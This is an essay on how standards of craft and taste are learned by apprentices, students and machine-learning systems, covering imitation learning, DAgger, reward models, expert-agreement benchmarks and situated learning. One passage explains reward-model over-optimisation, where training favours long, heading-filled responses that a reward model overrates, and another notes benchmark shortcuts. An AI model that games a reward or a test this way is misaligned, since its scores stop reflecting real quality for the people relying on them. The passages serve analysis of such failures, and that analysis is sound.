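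Kant still allowed for a good deal of imitation. Every art has a mechanical part, such as metre in poetry, which a pupil can learn by rule. The works of a genius also give rise to a school, whose members teach rules drawn from those works. Kant called it aping when a pupil copies even the blemishes, which the master left in only because removing them would have weakened the idea.

Polanyi's uncritical apprentice risks copying a master's quirks along with the skill. Kant's remark that an artist corrects his taste "by a variety of examples" points to a partial remedy. An apprentice who has copied ten tailors can see that only one of them hums while she cuts, so the humming is probably incidental. But he could also mistake a tailor's best discovery for a quirk if none of the others use it.

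### Learning to make stone tools by watching

Polanyi's claim is partly factual, and an experiment on toolmaking gives some idea of what a beginner can pick up by eye. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) had 184 students learn to make Oldowan tools, the sharp flakes that human ancestors were striking from lumps of stone 2.5 million years ago. Each student first spent five minutes testing flakes of varying quality on leather and sticks to find out what makes a flake cut well. The students could therefore recognise good work, at least roughly, before they tried to produce it.

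They then had five minutes to learn in one of five conditions. In the first, students saw only the flakes a tutor had made. In the second, they watched the tutor at work but could not interact. In the third, the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the student's grip. The fourth added gestures, and the fifth added speech. Each student then made as many good flakes as possible from a single piece of flint, and became the tutor for the next student in a chain that began with a trained toolmaker. Morgan and colleagues weighed, measured and graded more than 6,000 pieces of flint.

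These are their estimates for the first student in a chain:

| What the student had to learn from | Total quality of flakes | Usable share of flakes | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Watching, with a slower tutor who could adjust the grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
| The same, with gestures | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
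| The same, with gestures and speech | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

Students who watched a tutor did not clearly outperform students who saw only finished flakes on any of Morgan and colleagues' six measures. The estimates are imprecise, so watching may have helped a little. Students whose tutors could speak scored nearly twice as high on total quality as those who saw only flakes.

A person watching a toolmaker can see that one stone hits another, and roughly how hard. Whether a flake comes off also depends on exactly where the blow lands, how close it is to the edge of the flint, and the angle of that edge. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the strike is too fast for an observer to take in these details. A tutor can slow the movement down or point to the right spot. A tutor who can speak can also name the "platform angle", so the student knows what to look for and can pass the term on to the next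 student.

Even so, the benefit of teaching wore off quickly. By the fifth student in a chain, performance was similar in all conditions. The advice students gave one another about the angle became inaccurate early, while their advice about the edge stayed accurate for longer.

Five minutes is very short for a craft whose apprenticeships last several years, as Morgan and colleagues acknowledge. They don't rule out that students who only watched would have caught up with more time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Polanyi, whose apprentice keeps trying in the master's presence. But it suggests a limit on his argument. A master can pass on a rule she doesn't know about only if it leaves a trace the pupil can perceive, and a beginner may not notice the trace even when looking straight at it.

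Tutors who could speak could also gesture, so the experiment did not test speech alone. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) tested it in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* and found that students who had only spoken instruction did worse than students who had gestures, with or without speech. Speech seems to help students who are also being shown what to do, but it does not replace showing them.

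### Apprenticeship learning in machines

Machine learning has a technique called "apprenticeship learning". Abbeel and Ng (2004) began *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a difficulty that Polanyi would have recognised. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could write down a reward function, a formula that scores each situation, for driving well. It would have needed exact weights for keeping a safe distance, staying in lane, maintaining speed and so on.

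An engineer can avoid the problem by training a program to do whatever the expert did in each situation. But traffic varies, and small errors can lead the program into situations the expert never demonstrated. Abbeel and Ng instead used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

The engineer first chooses some features of a situation, φ₁ to φₖ, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights:

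R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. Anyone who follows a policy will encounter each feature a certain amount on average. Abbeel and Ng call the list of these averages the policy's feature expectations, μ(π), and they count later moments for less by multiplying in a discount, γ, at each step:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature averages, w · μ(π). If the learner's averages equal the expert's, their expected rewards are equal too, whatever the weights are. If the averages are within a small distance ε of each other and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert by a standard that nobody has written down.

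The algorithm reaches such a match in steps:

1. Start with any policy and work out its averages.
2. Find the weights by which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

The engineer can then inspect the policies in the collection and pick one, or have the program choose among several at random, with probabilities set so that the overall averages are close to the expert's.

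Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The program reproduced all five. In the nasty style, the average for collisions was .117 in the demonstration and .133 for the program. The program learned bad driving as easily as good driving, so someone other than the learner has to decide who counts as an expert.

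The method also may not recover the weights the expert used. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text that still teaches the technique, presents this as a convenience, since matching the averages is enough for good performance. But a learner could drive as well as the expert and still have the wrong weights for judging other people's driving.

### A quality that is not on the list

The guarantee covers only the features that the engineer chose. Suppose the learner makes jackets, and the engineer chose straight seams and a pattern that matches across them. Good tailors also care about how a jacket hangs when its wearer moves, but the engineer did not think of that. The table gives each quality's weight in the tailors' real standard and the share of jackets that have it.

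| Quality | Weight | Master's jackets | Learner's jackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight seams | .3 | .9 | .9 |
| Matched pattern | .3 | .8 | .8 |
| Hangs well in movement (not listed) | .4 | .9 | .2 |

By the real standard, the master scores .27 + .24 + .36 = .87 and the learner scores .27 + .24 + .08 = .59. But the algorithm compares only the first two rows, finds no difference under any weights, and stops. More of the master's jackets would not help, because the program would measure the same two things in each. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes more generally that several policies can produce the same averages, so matching the averages does not determine which policy the learner ends up with.

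Abbeel and Ng show that when the listed features do not quite capture the reward, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest amount the missing part can add or subtract in any situation. This bound is reassuring if the engineer knows the missing part is small, but here the missing part has the largest weight of the three.

A longer list of features would help, and an engineer could even include a separate feature for every action in every situation. But the number of demonstrations required in Abbeel and Ng's proof grows with the length of the list, and a long list will go out of date like any other written account of a standard.

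Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests another way to read the algorithm. In step 2, the program looks for a test that distinguishes the expert from every learner so far, and in step 4 it looks for a learner that passes the test. Imitation is complete when the available judge can no longer tell the learner from the expert, so the judge's skill limits how good the result can be. A written list of features is a poor judge, and skilled readers are much better ones.

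### Models trained on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The writers had no time limit and received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

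In the first condition, three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same materials as a prompt. In the second, the researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's complete works into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They left out the excerpts on which the writing tasks were based.

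Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates without special training. They chose the passage that was closer to the author's style or, in separate trials, the one that was better written. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader picked the machine's passage.

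| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than percentages. They divide the odds of picking the machine's passage by the odds of picking the human one, so a 74% chance becomes (.74 / .26) / (.26 / .74), or about 8. The percentages for the prompted models come from reversing this calculation.

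The trained writers' change of mind is the most informative result, because they were much harder to please at first and they agreed with one another. In the fine-tuned condition, their agreement on quality was .67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the other readers' agreement was .12. The other readers may have real preferences, but they hardly share a standard.

Some of the improvement came from removing features typical of machine writing. A detector of machine-written text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers had tended to reject the passages it rated most likely to be machine-written. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap in wording with the originals, so the models had not simply memorised passages. The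 amount an author had published made no visible difference.

The study collected 10,920 judgments, but all its results for fine-tuning rest on 30 machine-written texts, because each fine-tuned model contributed one passage. The trained writers' preference on quality was modest and could be close to even. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better from a prompt alone. The comparison was uneven, because the models had trained on everything the author had published while the writers were given 20 excerpts. The writers were also imitating someone else, which may not be how they do their best work.

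Later reports offer similar evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine-written passages, though people who choose to take a newspaper quiz are not a random sample. They also cite *New Yorker* reporting that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. Imitation can evidently teach a model to write well by the standards of trained judges, at least over a page or two.

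### When the author's books are already written

Every task in the study described a passage that the author had already written. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the tasks still required originality because the writer or model had to choose the words, syntax and voice. But the author had already decided the passage's subject and events. Novelists often depart from their earlier work through such decisions, and no writer or model in the study had to make them.

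The question about style would also count against a follower in Kant's sense. Someone who learned from Rushdie how to draw on the sources Rushdie used might write pages that sound nothing like his, and readers comparing them with his prose would mark them down. The question about quality is fairer to such a writer, but the study included no such writers because everyone was told to imitate.

To test revision with a historical cutoff, researchers could train a model on an author's first five novels and ask it to write the sixth. Resemblance to her actual sixth novel would be the wrong measure, because she could have written other good ones. Judges would have to decide whether the model's departures from the first five were improvements, and their own taste might need time to develop before they could tell. By Kant's criterion, a departure would have to become an example for other writers,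 and a blind comparison of two passages cannot show whether it has.

Imitation is also an uncertain way to teach a machine to recognise good work. A model fine-tuned on an author can compute how likely a passage is to be hers, but that may be a poor measure of quality, since her best page may be one of her least typical. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether their models could judge writing.

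The toolmaking students had an advantage because they handled poor flakes as well as good ones before they began. A learner who sees only good work has little evidence of what falls short. Someone who studies an author's published books, for example, doesn't see the drafts she threw away or the sentences she crossed out, and could learn a lot about her standard from them.

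## What expert correction adds, and reward models trained on expert ratings

An editor can show a novelist where her own draft goes wrong. Suppose she sends him a chapter in which two characters explain the plot to each other. When he marks the passage, she learns of a mistake she makes, which she might not have discovered from years of reading good novels.

### Why accurate feedback can fail

Students may improve little even when they regularly receive sound judgments of their work. To explain this, Sadler (1989) argued in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* that a student can improve only if she meets three conditions at once. She must have a concept of quality roughly like her teacher's, compare her work with it while she is still producing the work, and know some ways to bring the work closer to it.

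A student who gets a B− for a short story learns that her teacher thought it fell short, but not where or how to fix it. Sadler calls a grade like this a "one-way cipher". Comments can be just as unhelpful. If the teacher writes that the story lacks coherence, the student can't use the comment unless she already knows which parts of a story should fit together, and how. Ryle's chess player had the same trouble using his maxims.

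Handing out a full list of criteria would not solve the problem. Sadler collected at least 50 published criteria for written work, from accuracy to voice, and many of them affect one another, so changing the vocabulary may also change the tone. A teacher attends to a few criteria at a time and notices the rest only when a piece of work violates one. Small faults on ten criteria can together make a story bad, even if none is worth mentioning alone. A good judge also knows when a writer is right to break a rule, and Sadler considered this knowledge an important part of creativity.

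Teachers hold such standards mostly as tacit knowledge, which Sadler calls "guild knowledge" when they share it by marking together. He wants teachers to share it with students too. The teacher shows them several examples at each level of quality, so they can see how different two good stories may be. The students then judge work alongside the teacher, starting with one another's drafts, which answer the same assignment and contain a wide range of mistakes. Sadler quotes Polanyi on the apprentice who picks up unstated rules by copying how the master makes things. Sadler's student instead practises judging as the teacher does, so that she can correct her own work when the teacher isn't there.

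Sadler relies more on argument and teaching experience than on experiments, and he acknowledges that researchers had not thoroughly studied which ways of assessing writing lead students to improve. He also grants that learning to judge is not enough. A student may recognise a novel's theme when somebody names it but be unable to identify one herself.

The teacher's own standard can also shift. Sadler notes that teachers' sense of what is excellent depends on the other work they are marking, so an average essay may look better after five poor ones. This shift doesn't count as a revision of the standard, because no teacher would defend it with reasons.

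### Correcting a machine where it goes wrong

Suppose engineers train a program to copy a driver, and it makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions as long as the car is somewhere the driver has been. After a mistake, the car may be halfway onto the verge, where the driver never went. In the worst case, the program then gets every later decision wrong as well. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps, the expected number of wrong decisions could be as high as

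ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1) / 2

This comes to about 5 wrong decisions in a drive of 100 decisions and about 20 in a drive of 200, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the errors.

More demonstrations of good driving may not help much, since a good driver seldom visits the verge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, instead had the expert label situations that the learner itself reached. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

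1. Train a program on the expert's own driving.
2. Let the program drive, perhaps with the expert making some of the decisions, and record the situations that come up.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to everything collected so far, train the program on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that each new version of the program trains on every situation seen so far, not only those from the latest drive.

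In the worst case, errors now grow roughly in proportion to T, to about uεT, where u is the largest number of wrong decisions that one mistake can lead to if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 5 and ε is still one in 1,000, a drive of 100 decisions would contain half a wrong decision on average, and a drive of 200 would contain one.

Three conditions have to hold. The program must be able to match the expert closely in the situations its own actions lead to, because ε is now its error rate there. The engineers must run enough rounds. And u must be small, so an expert could recover from any mistake with little further loss. Driving often meets this last condition, but tailoring sometimes doesn't, because a tailor can let out a tight seam but can't undo a cut in the cloth.

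Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, where a person corrected the steering, and on Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program served as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games.

DAgger also needs an expert who can name the right action. A driving instructor can say "steer left", but a novelist asked for the right next sentence of another person's story may have no answer, or several. She will probably find it easier to say which of two finished versions is better.

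### Turning comparisons into scores

In reward modelling, experts make only that easier judgment. Engineers choose raters, collect their comparisons, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train a language model to score highly on it. Choosing raters assumes that engineers can tell who judges well.

To fit the scores, engineers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the difference between the scores of two responses, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

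P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Equal scores give a probability of .5, a gap of 1 gives about .73, and a gap of 2 gives about .88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A reward model fitted this way can rank one story above others without showing whether any of them is good. Sadler objected to ranking students for a similar reason, because a student is trying to become a good writer, not just a better one than her classmates.

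The formula also works in reverse. If a share p of raters prefer A, the gap that fits their choices is ln[p / (1 − p)]. Suppose 60 of 100 novelists prefer story A to story B:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(.6 / .4) = ln 1.5 ≈ .41

This figure fits two very different groups of novelists. In one, they all have roughly the same taste and lean slightly towards A, so each would choose it six times in ten. In the other, 60 novelists belong to a school that cares most about plot and always choose A, while 40 belong to a school that cares most about voice and always choose B. The first group shares one standard, with some noise in its choices, while the second is split between two standards and could stay split for years.

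Asking each novelist again a month later would tell the groups apart. Novelists in the first group would repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time (.6 × .6 + .4 × .4), while those in the second would always repeat it. But the reward model gets a gap of .41 either way, and it cannot record that there was a second school.

Training can then make the minority's preference almost disappear. Engineers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original language model. Under this penalty, an optimally trained model multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(gap/β). Suppose novelists prefer A to B by 60–40, the original model was equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1. The new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model writes A about 98% of the time.

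The score also leaves out the raters' reasons. One novelist may prefer A for its dialogue and another for its ending. Sadler observed that assessors can agree on a mark for different reasons, and that the same teacher can give an essay the same mark twice with different comments. A reward model trained only on the choices has to infer from many pairs which qualities the raters preferred, and it may infer wrongly.

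### How often experts agree

Researchers have measured agreement between experts mostly on benchmarks, which are tests for comparing models. A reward model trained on the same judgments would inherit the experts' disagreements.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. The people who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared work by models and professionals without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

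Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting cases where only one of them declared a tie as half an agreement. Tossing coins to pick winners would give 50% agreement, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. When other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they judged the model's work better in about 23% of their ratings.

An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, but it was less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour their own responses. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reran GDPval with AI judges that had a rubric for each task, and found that pairs of judges from three companies agreed 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. Their agreement doesn't prove that they judged well, because models trained on similar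 text may make the same mistakes.

GDPval leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge. Its agreement figures therefore come from work whose requirements people could mostly write down, and experts might agree less about a novel.

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, tests how well models answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A typical criterion might require the response to tell the patient to seek emergency care. Physicians also checked some responses themselves, judging one criterion at a time, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

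The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had just two judges. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases (2 × .77 × .23). They agreed more often than chance would predict, but their agreement was far from complete even with a written criterion.

Differences in how lenient physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to individual cases. Disagreement probably accounts for less than that, because the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad responses. In a more direct calculation, differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

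Physicians in the study split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors seem able to agree on how to answer a hard question as long as it is clear and includes the information they need. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

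No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement reflects settled differences of opinion, like those between the two schools of novelists, and how much reflects physicians' inconsistency in their own judgments. That inconsistency could be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and agreed with their own earlier diagnoses only 53% of the time.

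### Free judgment or a written rubric

Sadler describes two ways to judge complex work. In the analytic approach, the judge scores each criterion separately and combines the scores with a formula. In the other, the judge reacts to the whole work first and then looks for criteria that explain that reaction. GDPval's experts mostly used the second approach, while HealthBench uses the first.

A rubric can greatly improve an automated evaluator's agreement with experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes an evaluator of health advice that answers a branching set of yes-or-no questions. Its agreement with six medical experts was .876 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with .291 for an evaluator that gave each response an overall score. A rubric also preserves some of the reasons for a score. A student who can see which criteria their work failed could learn more than from a grade alone.

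Judges can agree and still be wrong. Sadler warned that when the aim is to help someone improve, the soundness of a judgment matters more than its consistency. A yes-or-no question gives judges less to disagree about, partly because it omits whatever its author did not think to ask. In Spangher and colleagues' study, written criteria missed much of the information in readers' votes on fiction.

*GAPS* (2025) also faults HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted the criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another, so different items may rest on different standards. *GAPS* proposes deriving criteria automatically from medical guidelines and the evidence behind them. These criteria would be easier to defend, but they might not credit a better treatment that a doctor finds before it appears in any guideline.

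Rubric scores can look odd. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench, physicians' answers scored lower than a model's, even though physicians wrote the criteria. The benchmark has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, each with its own criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 43.7 for physicians' answers, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, and 59.0 for the same model inside an OpenAI product for clinicians.

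The models may have written better answers. A doctor writing a rubric may also list everything a good answer could mention, including points a doctor answering a colleague would leave out because the colleague already knows them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI built both the benchmark and the winning product, and that benchmark scores do not necessarily carry over to real practice.

### A benchmark for taste

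Medical judgment can at least be checked against whether patients recover. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, tried to test judgment in fields with no such check. Their benchmark, TasteBench, contains 250 pairs of items: posters and photographs, brand designs, books, and technical designs such as software interfaces. Three experts chose the better item in each pair for its craft, coherence and suitability for its purpose, without seeing figures for likes or views.

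The experts were unanimous on 247 pairs. Five AI models chose the same item as the experts in every pair from the brand, book and technical groups, and in 84% to 91% of the visual pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the pairs were too easy, and recommend treating a field in which every model gets full marks as unmeasured rather than solved.

Wu and colleagues also found two ways to score well without any taste. The better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have got that score. A program that looked only for telltale words in the filenames scored 91.2%. They shuffled the positions before testing the AI models, so position does not explain the models' perfect scores. They recommend removing telltale words from filenames.

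These results are all measured, but the parts of TasteBench most relevant to a changing standard are only planned. In one planned test, models would judge by the standards of a particular era or group, so the better poster for the year 2000 might not be the better one for the 2020s. Wu and colleagues have prepared some pairs for this test, but no expert has labelled them and no model has taken it. They also have not yet checked whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy, or whether expert judgments differ from what attracts clicks.

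Asking a model to judge work by the standards of a named era would partly test whether it understands how standards are revised. A model that passed would know roughly how standards had changed, but it might only be recalling what critics have since written about each period.

TasteBench's scoring rules could work against such a test, because they exclude pairs on which fewer than 60% of experts agree. In the first round, three experts judged each pair, so at least two always agreed and the rule removed nothing. With a panel of 100, it would remove a pair that split the experts 55 to 45, and a new style may well produce such splits before most experts have learned to see what is good about it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may discard interesting disagreements about taste.

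### Why raters may mark down new work

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) found evidence that raters are biased towards familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes this bias as a tendency to prefer responses to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained on human preferences, so the probability it assigns to a piece of writing roughly measures how conventional the writing is.

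Some of this preference may be reasonable, since conventional sentences are often easier to read and one of two equally correct responses can be clearer. But a preference for the conventional is a serious problem for work that extends a standard, because such work is unusual when it first appears.

Suppose a new kind of story is better than a conventional one by .3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but raters take off .7 because it is unfamiliar. The gap becomes −.4, so about 60 of 100 raters will choose the conventional story. A reward model that learns their choices perfectly will learn the penalty too, and more comparisons from the same kind of rater will only make its estimate of the penalty more precise. Reinforcement learning could then turn the 60–40 split into something like 98–2, as it did with the two schools.

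Experts may be less prone to the bias than other raters. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study suggests this, since the trained writers in it disliked typical machine prose. But MacIntyre's account of practices gives some reason to expect a bias in experts too, because their training taught them the best standards realised *so far*.

Training on preferences tends to narrow what a model writes. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to prevent this. Some developers deliberately keep rare good responses, and others reward novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Zhang and colleagues change the request instead of the training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then choosing one at random according to those probabilities. This brings out variety that the model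 still has but would not normally show.

None of these methods can distinguish a valuable departure from a pointless one. As Kant remarked, nonsense can be original, so rewarding surprise also rewards nonsense. Someone still has to judge which surprising stories are good, and raters who penalise the unfamiliar will do this badly.

Training also does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models trained on examples, without preferences, can produce output that is either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

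### Over-optimisation and the price of fresh ratings

A reward model that rates most responses accurately can still become misleading when a language model trains against it for too long. Suppose it badly overrates one response in 1,000, perhaps because the response is long and full of confident headings. If engineers use it to pick the best of 10 responses, the chance that the 10 include an overrated one is only 1%. If they use it to pick the best of 1,000, the chance is 63%, and the overrated response will probably be picked. Reinforcement learning optimises for high ratings much more strongly than this, and each update makes whatever earned them more common. Researchers call the result *over-optimisation*, and it is a case of Goodhart's law.

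Response length is a common example. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that it can influence automated evaluations, which is why HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises engineers to watch the variety of responses, the share of phrases that are not repeats, and the spread of reward scores. If all three fall together, the model has probably settled into a few repetitive answers that score well.

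Engineers can update the reward model by showing experts what the language model now writes, collecting new comparisons and fitting the reward model again. This applies DAgger's idea to preferences, because the experts judge outputs that the learner actually produces. If the language model has learned to fill its answers with headings, the experts will see them and can mark them down. If the experts' standard has changed since the last round, the new comparisons will reflect that too, but engineers will have to decide how much weight to give the older ones.

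New ratings are expensive when the work is hard to judge. In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work on a task they had not graded before, at a cost of about $86. At that rate, 10,000 assessments would cost $860,000 and take about 18,000 hours, or nearly nine years of one person's full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the $86 figure from median wages and say that experienced professionals probably cost more. Short stories would take less time to compare, and novels much more.

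Raters can't judge work they aren't shown, however much is spent on ratings. Suppose earlier rounds of training have left a model with a one-in-a-million chance, per response, of writing something as new as Rembrandt's portraits once were. Then 10,000 new comparisons of two responses each have about a 2% chance of including even one example.

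## Learning by taking part in a community's work

An apprentice in a workshop hands in pieces for correction, but she also fetches thread, overhears customers complaining, and finishes garments that somebody will wear. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a craft mainly by doing a growing share of its real work. MacIntyre also thought that people could learn a practice's standards only by taking part in it, but he said little about how newcomers start.

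### Legitimate peripheral participation

Lave and Wenger called this kind of learning *legitimate peripheral participation*. "Participation" means that the learner takes part in the activity she is learning. A student who solves physics exercises is doing schoolwork rather than the work of a physicist. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* quotes them as saying that learning involves "the whole person rather than 'receiving' a body of factual knowledge".

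"Peripheral" means that the learner does only some of the work, usually where her mistakes do little harm. Lave and Wenger contrasted this with *full* participation rather than "central" participation because they did not think such a community has a single centre. "Legitimate" means that the members accept her presence, so she can watch, ask questions and handle the materials, whereas an outsider might be told to leave.

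Lave and Wenger called the group a *community of practice*, and they used the term more broadly than MacIntyre would have. One of their five cases is a team of naval quartermasters who plot a ship's position, which is either right or wrong. The theory therefore covers fixed standards as well as open-ended ones. They offered it as a way to analyse learning wherever it happens, not as a recommendation that schools bring back apprenticeship.

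### Tailors who learn to cut last

Lave studied Vai and Gola tailors in Liberia in the 1970s. *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, a web page of long extracts from the book, includes her description of their shops. Several masters worked in each shop, and each master ran a business, made clothes and supervised apprentices. They mostly sold cheap ready-made trousers to poor customers. An apprenticeship lasted five years on average.

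Apprentices began with hats and children's underwear and ended with a formal suit. For each garment, they learned the steps in reverse order. An apprentice first sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and later to cut them out.

Lave saw two advantages in this order. An apprentice who hems trousers handles a whole garment, so he learns how it is constructed. When he later sews the pieces together, he learns why they are shaped as they are. The order also spares him serious failures, because he cuts cloth only after working with many pieces that others have cut well or badly.

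The apprentice learned each step in two phases. In what Lave calls the "way in", he watched and then attempted a rough version. In the practice phase, he repeated a whole stage of production from beginning to end, even if he was already good at parts of it.

### Butchers who could not see the cutting

Lave and Wenger also included a case of failed apprenticeship, from Hannah Meara Marshall's 1972 study of butchers' apprentices in American supermarkets. The apprentices attended a trade school and trained on the job. The school taught some skills that the supermarkets hardly used, such as sharpening knives, which the supermarkets left to an outside company.

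In the shops, managers saved money by giving each worker the task he already did efficiently. An apprentice who could run the wrapping machine might stay there, possibly for years, until another apprentice arrived to take over. In some shops the machine stood where he couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat. One apprentice told Marshall that he was afraid to go into the back room because the men there knew so much and he knew nothing.

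Customers paid for the work of both groups of apprentices, so doing real work is evidently not enough. The tailors' apprentices could also see every stage of the work, which lets people learn things that nobody set out to teach them. The butchers' apprentices had little chance to learn this way. Brown and Duguid (1996), in *Stolen Knowledge*, quote the poet Rabindranath Tagore, who learned nothing from a great musician's deliberate lessons but casually picked up "a certain amount of stolen knowledge".

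When the work has real stakes, a learner gets feedback without anyone arranging it, since badly made trousers don't sell, and the master has a reason to correct him. But stakes can also work against learning. The supermarket managers kept apprentices at the wrapping machine because the meat department had to make money. Lave and Wenger warned that employers can turn apprentices into "a cheap source of unskilled labor".

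Learners notice new things when their responsibilities change. A butcher's apprentice who has spent three years wrapping meat may be very good at judging wrapping, but he has had no reason to notice how the meat lies under the knife. Giving beginners more responsibility carries risks, so the naval quartermasters had a novice stand watch beside an experienced colleague, who could take over if the novice got into trouble.

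These case studies can't show how much each of the three contributes. The tailors and butchers differed in many other ways, and neither study had a comparison group or a measure of how good the apprentices became. The tailors' apprentices might have learned faster with some lessons.

### Newcomers who replace their teachers

A master tailor who trains an apprentice well is also training a competitor. If he never teaches anyone to cut, he keeps his customers, but his way of cutting ends with him. The apprentice needs the trade to continue as it is, because that is the trade he is trying to join, but he will be working in it long after the master retires and may want to change it.

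Newcomers keep a practice going, but they also displace the people they learned from. Lave and Wenger called this the contradiction between continuity and displacement. As Andy Matuschak's note *Situated Learning* puts it, the community "in turn changes through their involvement". Suppose an apprentice tailor thinks his master's funeral jackets are too loose. His opinion hardly matters while he is hemming them. Once he cuts jackets for his own customers, many of whom are his age, he can make them closer-fitting, and his apprentices will learn on those.

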